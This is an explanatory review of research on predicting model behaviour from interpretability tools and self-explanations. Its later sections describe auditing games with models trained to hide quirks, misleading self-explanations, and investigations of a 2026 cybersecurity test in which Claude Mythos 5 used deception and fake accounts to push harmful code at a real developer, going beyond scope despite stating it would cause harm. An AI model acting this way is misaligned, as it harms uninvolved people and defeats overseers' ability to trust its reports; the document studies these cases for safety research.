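A hierarchical head looks like part of the mechanism for the nested rule. Li and colleagues tested this by ablation, forcing every head in the bracket models to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but it often had a large effect on new strings. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24, so ablation on familiar strings would have been a poor guide to what a model relied on with new ones. The researchers suggest that the models have backups that work on familiar strings but not on unusual ones.

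The two main kinds of hierarchical head were violation-detecting heads, which always favour violations, and sign-matching heads, which favour them only if the whole string has more closing brackets than opening ones, and otherwise favour the other positions. Models with either kind tended to follow the nested rule. But ablating the heads made models follow the rule less if their heads were violation-detecting on the new strings, and more if they were sign-matching, so the sign-matching heads had been suppressing the rule.

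Some heads also changed role between familiar and new strings. Every new string had equal numbers of each bracket, so the sign-matching heads should have favoured the positions that were not violations. Instead, 25 per cent of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the new ones. None of the violation-detecting heads made the opposite switch. Seventy-seven per cent of all the heads that were hierarchical on familiar strings were still hierarchical on new ones.

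To predict a model's behaviour in advance, we have to classify its heads by what they do on familiar strings. When the researchers grouped the models that way, ablating either kind of head tended to weaken the nested rule. The suppression appeared only when they classified the heads by what they did on new strings, which nobody could have known beforehand. So a head can suppress a rule it is associated with, but the heads that could have been used for prediction mostly seem to have supported it.

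Ablating the heads in the question-forming models changed the frequency of main-auxiliary movement by less than one percentage point on average. The heads were a sign that a model followed the rule, but the researchers found no evidence that the models needed them. Li and colleagues present the suppression in the bracket models as proof that it can happen, and do not claim that it is common.

Components sometimes keep the same role. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) followed a 124-million-parameter model as its training switched from one collection of web text to another. Five heads that help the model continue repeated sequences stayed in the same circuit. The two collections were fairly similar, though, and the paper warns that a switch to code or other languages might have changed more.

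Researchers can also look for components that are less likely to change. *Certified Circuits* (2026) searched for the circuit behind each category in an image classifier, first with ordinary pictures and then with unusual ones. It measured overlap by dividing the number of components the two circuits shared by the number in at least one of them. If each circuit has 10 components and they share 8, the overlap is 8 out of 12, or 0.67. A method that left out components whose importance varied with the data generally found more overlap than standard methods. On one set of unusual images, however, the overlap varied widely between categories with every method.

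### Does the model have to use a feature for it to be a reliable sign?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. On this causal view, other features may go along with right answers in familiar data, but nothing ensures that they will keep doing so. Li and colleagues think a reliable sign is enough. They point out that geneticists have linked red hair to how people respond to painkillers, which is useful even though changing someone's hair colour would not change their response. They call their position instrumentalist, after the view in the philosophy of science that theories are tools for prediction and need not describe what is really there.

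Both groups could be right because they were predicting different things. Huang and colleagues predicted which of a single model's answers were wrong, whereas Li and colleagues predicted which rule a whole model would follow. A head that develops as a by-product of learning the nested rule could help identify the models that learned it, but it might not help predict when one of those models will answer incorrectly.

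A result in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) seems to favour the causal reading. They ranked 48 image classifiers using a score meant to predict how well each would do on an unfamiliar style of picture. The score is the average similarity between the circuits a classifier uses for the same category in different styles, such as photographs and sketches, minus the average similarity between its circuits for different categories. For example, if a classifier's circuits for dogs have a similarity of 0.8 across two styles and its circuits for horses 0.7, while dog and horse circuits have similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 with each other, the score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

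The ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by actual accuracy. For three methods that compare activations instead of circuits, the correlations were 0.58, 0.23 and 0.14. But this result is also a correlation across a population of models, and an instrumentalist could accept it. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the ranking becomes correct with enough sampled styles, assuming that more accurate classifiers have higher scores. They checked that assumption by experiment but did not derive it.

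Researchers sometimes do not need a model's internals, because its output already contains the information a probe would find. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) studied language models that make yes-or-no judgments. One with 0.6 billion parameters always answered "yes", but the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" was larger when "yes" was correct. Moving the threshold between the two answers raised its accuracy to 81 per cent. In a model with 4 billion parameters, this gap distinguished cases where "yes" was correct from cases where "no" was correct as well as the best probe of the internals did. However, the results of Huang and colleagues suggest caution about relying on the output when the inputs are new.

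Probes can also fail on new inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes of Google's Gemini models performed poorly on long texts and multi-turn conversations, both common in ordinary use.

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) made prediction the goal of training. One part of their system turns a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and another uses the list to answer questions about how the model will behave. The system can detect attempts to get round a model's safety training and secret hints in a prompt. The method doesn't require first showing that the model uses the listed concepts. This suits an instrumentalist, but a supporter of the causal reading would want to know how well the system works on inputs very unlike those in its training.

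To help settle the dispute, researchers could choose two sets of features that predict behaviour equally well on familiar inputs, one that the models use and one that they do not. They would then compare both sets on several kinds of new input. If the unused features did just as well, the instrumentalists would be right. If they failed sooner, that would support the causal reading. The two probes that Huang and colleagues placed in their price and city tasks come close to this test, and the result favours the causal reading. But one probe reads activations at the end of the prompt, which may also help produce the answer, so we cannot treat it as measuring an unused feature.

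The researchers should repeat the comparison after retraining the models, because training could stop a sign from predicting the behaviour. If developers penalised a model for having hierarchical heads, the heads might disappear while the nested rule remained. Doctors made a similar mistake when they suppressed extra heartbeats, a sign of danger, without making their patients safer.

### From bracket strings to real models

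Li and colleagues could train 270 bracket models because the largest had only about 153,000 parameters. A company that wants to know how its newest language model will behave has only one or a few models and cannot train hundreds more to learn which signs go with which rules. It could study smaller models, but it would have to assume that the same signs work in larger ones. Li and colleagues note that individual attention heads may matter less in larger models.

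The bracket task was also artificial because the researchers knew the two main rules in advance and designed the data to separate them. Even so, some models followed a third rule they had not planned for. Nobody has a list of the rules that a large language model might follow when it refuses a request. Counterfactual simulation has a similar limit, since someone must first propose an algorithm for the task and find where the model carries it out. Huang and colleagues reply that software may take over some of this work, and that even partial knowledge of a mechanism can be useful.

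*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic test, a competition to predict whether a model that has solved a difficult mathematics problem can also solve altered versions, such as a geometry problem with different side lengths. Entrants may use the model's internals, its output probabilities or both. Unlike counterfactual simulation, the competition requires them to predict answers they have not seen.

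Before the competition, the organisers tried two simple methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. A probe was right 58 per cent of the time, and a method based on the model's uncertainty while reasoning was right 69 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The margins of error were 7.5 and 10 percentage points, so the difference between the methods may not be real. Neither method relied on a known mechanism for solving the problems, so these figures are a baseline that methods based on better knowledge of the internals would have to beat.

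None of these experiments compared a mechanistic explanation with a contrastive one. The comparisons were with confidence scores, probes, similarity measures and training settings. For the bracket models, a contrastive test would have been much less work than studying the attention heads. Anyone who knew the two rules could give a model `(())` and then `)(()`, and whether the label changed would reveal a lot about which rule the model followed. Studying the internals is more useful when nobody knows which input to try, as with the "@@" that disrupted Claude's counting.

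## Experiments that test explanations of single outputs by prediction

Language models can explain their own answers in ordinary words, and researchers can test those explanations by prediction too. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation of one answer helps people predict the model's answers to related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, we would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. This is a prediction about the model's answer, so it can be correct even though penguins can't fly.

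When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, it said yes, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and bacon is pork. A reader would then expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it isn't. The explanation was sensible but gave readers the wrong idea of how the model would behave.

Chen and colleagues scored explanations on precision and generality. Precision is the proportion of people's predictions that match the model's answers, counting only questions that the explanation bears on. Generality is one minus the average similarity between those questions, so an explanation that covers only near-copies of the original question scores low. On yes-or-no questions, the precision of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations was about 80 per cent. Explanations that people found more convincing were no more precise.

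### How much an explanation adds

A precision of 80 per cent is hard to interpret, because someone who saw only the model's first answer might have predicted the others almost as well. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had observers predict each answer both without the explanation and with it. They call their measure normalised simulatability gain:

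gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For the small model Gemma 3 4B, observers were right 70.4 per cent of the time without its explanations and 81.2 per cent with them. The explanations therefore removed 10.8 of the 29.6 percentage points of error, a gain of about 0.37. A gain of 1 would mean that observers made no mistakes with the explanations, and a negative gain would mean that they made more mistakes with them than without.

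Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models that were available in January 2026, using 7,000 pairs of cases. Most of the cases came from six public datasets about matters such as heart disease, income and whether an employee will soon leave a job, and the rest were computer-generated moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two details. Five language models, four of them also among the 18, acted as the observers. The gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent:

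| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 37% |

Very small models gave the least helpful explanations, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not do consistently better.

Some of the gain came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict changes that did not happen. When a model's answer stayed the same from one case to the next, observers without the explanation wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39 per cent of the time, depending on the observer. With the explanation, they did so 12 to 20 per cent of the time. A simple warning that small edits often change nothing might have achieved part of this reduction. The two strongest observers, which made this error less often, gained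 only about 5 percentage points in accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

### When the stated reason is wrong

Many explanations failed despite the average gain. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model. This count may include cases where the observers would have been wrong without the explanation.

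One example is a moral dilemma about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. It can continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that both options would kill four people, and that staying on course is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. Mayne and colleagues then swapped the sexes, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing. GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same reversal.

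The principle of staying on course applies equally to both versions, so it can't explain why the models continued in one but swerved in the other. It fails Lipton's difference condition, just as syphilis does when both patients have it. The sex of the victims seems to have made the difference, but neither model gave that as its reason. However, each model answered each version only once, so any particular reversal could be due to chance.

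An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year. It gave her job as an executive as the main reason and did not mention her race or marital status. When the description changed to a black, divorced woman with the same job, it predicted that she earned less. Both details changed at once, so we don't know which of them mattered.

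Explanations of moral dilemmas were the least useful, with an average gain of 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for predictions about diabetes. For one of the Gemma models, the gain on moral dilemmas was −30 per cent, meaning that its explanations made observers' predictions worse.

### People gained less than models did

Mayne and colleagues used only language models as observers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well. They showed 28 volunteers yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered and asked them to predict its answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them.

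Hong and Roth suspected that the results would depend on how they wrote the follow-ups, so they tried seven methods. For three of these, they had different language models write the new questions. For the other four, they changed the original in a specific way:

- replacing a key word with a related one
- changing a word such as "all" to "some"
- adding a relevant fact
- reversing something that the question took for granted, for example by asking about a president where the original asked about a king

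With the explanations, people's accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The largest gain in accuracy was 6 percentage points, on questions with an added fact. Accuracy hardly changed on the questions written by language models. When the follow-up reversed an assumption, people were right only 36 per cent of the time without explanations and 40 per cent with them, both worse than guessing.

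The volunteers' notes help to show why. The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up. They helped little when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't covered, and a persuasive but irrelevant detail sometimes led volunteers to abandon a correct prediction.

Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges, which gained much more than the volunteers did, about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one. Unlike the volunteers, the judges first had to decide whether they could infer an answer, so part of their gain may come from attempting more predictions. On the questions that people also answered, a judge's predictions matched people's only about 60 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with one another, but on a different set of judgments.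 The gains that Mayne and colleagues found are therefore good evidence that the explanations contain useful information, but weaker evidence that a human reader would benefit from it.

### Finding odd behaviour and editing the prompt

The datasets that Mayne and colleagues used list a few features that might matter, such as age and salary. In an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, almost anything in the prompt might matter. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE to find and explain unexpected behaviour in such conversations. It has four steps:

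1. Run the model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have another language model read the responses and flag behaviour that seems unexpected.
3. Have an AI agent edit the prompt, collect 30 new responses, and measure how often the behaviour now occurs. The agent repeats this with about 10 to 15 different edits, including some that test rival explanations.
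4. Have a language model judge how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function with two inputs, "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. If max is 10 and min is 2, rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this sort of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made it in 1 of 30.

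The agent tried other edits too:

| Edit | Responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment saying what each input does | 73% |
| Rename the inputs "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Rename them "a" and "b" | 3% |

The explanation is that names suggesting an upper and a lower limit led Gemma to answer as if the results would stay between those limits. This contrastive explanation was tested against several foils, and it suggests what would happen with untried names, such as "highest" and "lowest". It doesn't cover how the names produce the mistake inside the network.

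Many of the agent's explanations probably missed something, so Karvonen and colleagues used the measured results to write claims about particular edits. Each claim is that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out everything in between. Renaming the inputs "a" and "b" changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The false claims are plausible because the agent had thought each of those edits worth trying. They then removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that did not recur when they repeated the edit.

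### Three tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test whether looking inside a model helps to predict what it will do. A language model acted as the predictor. It read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It did this either with the conversation alone or with one of three tools:

- An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
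- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description in words of the activations at a chosen token.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks those activations down into a small number of features, each with a short label.

The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma, measured by AUC-ROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
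|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also did not help with a second model, Qwen3-8B. Letting the predictor use them more often made no difference, and neither did having another AI system try overnight to improve the instructions.

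The predictors did use the tools, which sometimes helped. In one case, Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't write text. The predictor had to judge whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions gave no sign that Gemma was distinguishing models that can write from models that can't, so the predictor correctly concluded that the addition would have no effect.

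In another case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned, because it had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly decided that changing the default would make no difference. Without those descriptions, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

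The tools usually described both what the edit would change and the behaviour it might affect, but almost never the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues checked 479 true claims and found an explicit statement of the cause in the autoencoder's descriptions for only three. Weaker clues appeared for 47 per cent of the true claims but also for 30 per cent of the false ones, and they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already learn from the conversation.

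Karvonen and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case researchers would need to study the weights or trace circuits. The information may be there, but today's tools may be unable to extract it. Or the tools may work but need better instructions.

The rules of the test also allowed the predictor to read the activations but not to change them or edit the prompt. Editing the prompt would have revealed the answer, and changing the activations would have nearly revealed it. The restriction was reasonable, but it excluded activation patching, the method behind much of what researchers know about circuits. We also don't know how well any predictor could do under these rules, since some results may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

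Supporters of these tools sometimes say they are meant to suggest explanations that researchers can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a model's behaviour. In one, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because somebody had translated prompts in its training data into English without translating the responses. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for the five most likely causes, ten times per case. The published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time in every case. Four cases are too few to settle whether these tools are useful for suggesting explanations, but in these cases informed guessing would soon have produced the same suggestion.

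### Why such tools can find an implanted quirk

The same kinds of tools had looked more useful in auditing games, where researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and challenge others to find it. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger test. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 quirks, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit to it. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its quirk, succeeding if any was right.

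How much the tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Some models learned their quirk from documents that described it, and learned to hide it by imitating evasive answers. For these, tools that read or altered activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. For models that learned the quirk from example conversations, these tools made almost no difference. When the training against confessions also penalised the model for confessing, they lowered the success rate by 3 or 4 percentage points. The best tools gave each model a large variety of prompts without examining its internals, and the most successful raised the agent's overall success rate from 35.5 to 58 per cent.

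The claim by Karvonen and colleagues that such tools clearly helped in auditing games is true only of some models and some quirks. One success involved models that expressed scepticism about laws regulating AI. The agent found this quirk in 1 of 16 attempts by questioning alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to what the tools have to reveal. Narrow training of this kind often leaves traces in a model's activations even when the prompt is unrelated to the quirk. If researchers have trained a model to keep a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for active concepts that don't appear in the prompt. Gemma's mistake about the random numbers came from the words "max" and "min", which were already in the prompt, so the predictor learned nothing new from a tool that reported them. The predictor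 needed to know whether those words caused the mistake, which can't be determined from a list of active concepts.

The two tests also differ in that an auditor tries to find out what a model is disposed to do, whereas Karvonen and colleagues' predictor already knew what the model had done and had to judge what that behaviour depended on. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that quirks from narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

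### Does a model know itself better than others do?

If a model has special knowledge of its own workings, its explanations could contain information that no outside observer could work out. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. In all five model families, observers predicted the model's behaviour better with its own explanation, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with a model's own explanations and 31.7 per cent with another model's.

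In one case, both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a woman in a sales department would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had been there for less than two years, while Sonnet's emphasized that her pay was low for her age and education. Mayne and colleagues then asked both models about a woman with a higher degree who had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, but Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly when given that model's explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

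Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the same 23,944 examples to predict how edits would change Qwen's behaviour. Qwen should have done better if it could use information about itself that Llama lacked, but it did not. When they repeated the experiment with Llama's behaviour, Llama did no better than Qwen.

They also found that models' ordinary explanations of their odd behaviour did not help observers predict the effects of edits. Training the models to give better explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations became specific and confident without being reliable. In another case, Qwen3-8B chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of shows and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. It chose the show in 30 of 30 responses when the show was listed first, and in 4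 of 30 when the show was listed last.

The results can both be right because the tasks differ. Mayne and colleagues mostly asked about short descriptions with 8 to 13 features, where a model need only say which features it considers important. Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviour because it was surprising, and much of it consisted of mistakes. A model might not have made the mistake if it had been able to recognise that the names "max" and "min" were misleading it.

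The two experiments also used different outsiders. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, the outsiders were models explaining their own answers, and they had never studied the model that observers had to predict. The outsider in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment had thousands of examples of the other model's behaviour. Someone who believes that low pay makes people leave their jobs will say so when asked, and will probably judge the next employee the same way. They can do this without any special view of their own brain, and a colleague who had watched them judge thousands of employees might predict their judgements just as well. Mayne and colleagues' experiment doesn't rule out this simpler account, although they conclude that models have privileged access to their own decision-making.

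Another group used the same pair of models as Karvonen and colleagues and did find an advantage, in a narrower task where the model had to say whether removing a hint would change its answer. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or that it might appear in their broader task with more training data.

### What the edits leave out

All these experiments mainly test small changes to an input. Apart from the moral dilemmas, the cases in Mayne and colleagues' main experiment differed in at most two features. When the researchers allowed up to five differences for one model, the gain from its explanations shrank. Karvonen and colleagues also tried their trained predictors on an unfamiliar kind of conversation, in which an AI system had put the model through difficult scenarios. The predictors still did well, but each question was again about an edit to a conversation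 they could read. None of the experiments asked people or models to use an explanation of one case to predict how the model would behave on an unrelated input or after retraining.

These experiments also don't test mechanistic explanations, even though three of the tools look inside the network. Reading activations shows a network's state while it processes one prompt, but we can predict how that state would change if we know how the network's parts affect one another. Similarly, a gauge on a boiler shows the pressure, but we need to know how the safety valve works to predict what will happen if the pressure doubles. Huang and colleagues had that sort of knowledge about a model when they predicted its mistakes, whereas Karvonen and colleagues' predictors had information only about the network's state.

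Nobody needs a tool to predict what an edit does, because anyone who can run the model can try the edit. Karvonen and colleagues see their test as practice for questions that no edit can settle cleanly, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Developers already use tools of this kind on such questions and have no independent way to check the answers. If a tool fails the test, there is less reason to trust those answers.

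## Investigations of single incidents involving AI agents

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 used deception to try to get harmful code into a project run by a developer who had nothing to do with the test. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) reports that it caused no real-world harm. Investigators had to explain a single event that they could not safely repeat on the real internet.

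The test asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic's generally available models have. In 9 of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people or organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that the instructions for some challenges mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. In a statement quoted in The Record, AISI accepted that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour.

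These causes lie in the model's surroundings, so examining the model alone would not reveal them, just as taking the electric drill apart would not reveal that it was inside a nuclear reactor. Internet access made the act possible but does not explain why the model went ahead rather than stopping, which AISI also wanted to know.

### Would the truth have stopped it?

While it worked, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. This suggests a simple contrastive explanation, that the model went ahead because it took a real person for a simulated one. If so, it should have stopped once it had good evidence that the person was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this for AISI:

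1. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so from time to time the model writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took a summary from just before the model submitted the code, and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones.
2. They added up to 16 statements suggesting or saying outright that the developer was a real person unrelated to the test, and that the model was on the real internet.
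3. They let the model resume its task for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access made up the responses of websites and tools, so nothing the model did could affect anyone.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all sixteen, it continued in each of 25 runs. The researchers counted a run as continuing if the model acted against the developer, tried to, or prepared to. A model that stopped one time in ten would have a 7 per cent chance of continuing 25 times in a row, so Mythos 5 probably stops less often than that under these conditions.

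The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. The model still continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent.

These results are evidence against the idea that missing information made the difference. The model had the information in the edited summary and could state what followed from it, but went ahead anyway. The prohibition did make a difference, stopping the model in 22 of 25 runs, while the facts alone stopped it in none.

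The experiment does not rule out that a false conclusion played some part, because new evidence does not always change what a model concludes. In some runs Mythos 5 still said that the developer was simulated after the researchers had made clear that the developer was real. The researchers also intervened only when the model was about to carry out its plan, and the same facts might have mattered more earlier. XenoSpectrum reports that models attacked less when they recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once they had begun. People also normally put prohibitions in their instructions, and a prohibition might carry less weight in a model's notes to itself.

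### Reasons that all pointed one way

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave when they asked it whether the developer was real, and listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid. In 90 per cent of its answers, the model cited a file showing that the developer's project was set up for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the developer was part of the exercise, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 34 per cent, it argued that the exercise must be solvable, so the developer must be part of the solution, which assumes what it was trying to prove. In 12 per cent, it took dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

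All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated. Mythos 5 also used more of them than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task. They admit that their evidence is indirect, because they had little information about the model's training.

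If they are right, the model's stated reason was partly a cause of its course of action and partly a result of it. GPT-5.2's stated reason for keeping a self-driving car on course was similarly unreliable.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued even though they said, when asked, that this would harm a real person. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued. When the question was only whether the developer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models. Reading the models' reasoning would not have been enough to find the mismatch, because the reasoning mentioned possible harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs where a model attacked, depending on the model.

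### From one event to a disposition

All these runs started from one incident, so they could not show whether the model would behave this way elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore used 100 simulated scenarios, each a cybersecurity challenge with a stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. They ran eight models and counted how often each tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider:

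| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
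| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Across many scenarios, Mythos 5 tends to do the sort of thing that happened in July, and several other models sometimes do it too. The July incident was therefore not a freak result, and what needs explaining is now a disposition rather than a single event.

The last column matters for prediction. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical difficulties. If those difficulties disappeared, or it got better at overcoming them, we should expect its rate to rise. In this respect, GPT-5.5 resembles the fragile glass in good packing material. However, the models gave these reasons themselves, and the inquiry had already shown that such reasons can be unreliable. The rate for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs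 it ran out of room for text before the scenario ended.

A model's suspicions can distort the rates in either direction. It may attack because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and nobody can get hurt, or hold back because it thinks researchers are testing its conduct. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the responses it received were made up, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of a conduct test in only 2 per cent of runs, whereas the later Claude models considered it much more often.

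The drop from 60 per cent to 1 per cent or less could therefore mean that Anthropic's newer models behave better, or that they are better at recognising this kind of test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed, while AISI says it cannot separate the two explanations. A fair comparison needs scenarios that newer models cannot distinguish from real work, and AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic.

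The 60 per cent rate comes from scenarios that the researchers wrote to resemble the incident, each starting after permitted methods had already failed. It is not the rate at which Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary use, and the rate could be far lower in other situations.

### Three incidents with different causes

Anthropic investigated the July incident separately, though it shared findings with AISI. In its October assessment, Anthropic rated the incident about as serious as an earlier one involving the same model. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the assessment's description of the behaviour as "a severe form of dishonesty". METR, which evaluates AI models, is to review the case independently.

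The earlier incident was one of four that Anthropic had assessed in September 2026. In each, a Claude model gained access to real organisations' systems during a cybersecurity test. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, it suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". By then its researchers had rerun parts of the three incidents with edited evidence. The edits that mattered were different each time:

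| Model | Edit with little or no effect | Edit with a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. | A line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet. It never went ahead by the same route. |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business. It went ahead in 67% of runs, compared with 69% without the record. | A notice on the target's system forbidding access lowered this to 23%. A note in the instructions forbidding access lowered it to 0%. |
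| An internal research model | A fictional company's name in place of a real one. It stopped in 0% of runs, compared with 5.5% with the real name. | Permission to give up if the task was broken. It gave up in every run that started when its target disappeared. |

Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. As Anthropic's researchers had expected, further evidence that the situation was real made no difference to the model, but whether it had permission did matter.

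The case of the internal research model shows how explaining a single outcome can mislead. In the original run, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. When the researchers reran it from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. The real name did matter, since the model never stopped without it, but the model usually carried on even when the name was there. The original record alone could therefore wrongly suggest that this model stops when it finds out that a target is real. As with unstable refusals, an explanation needs to account for how often the model stops.

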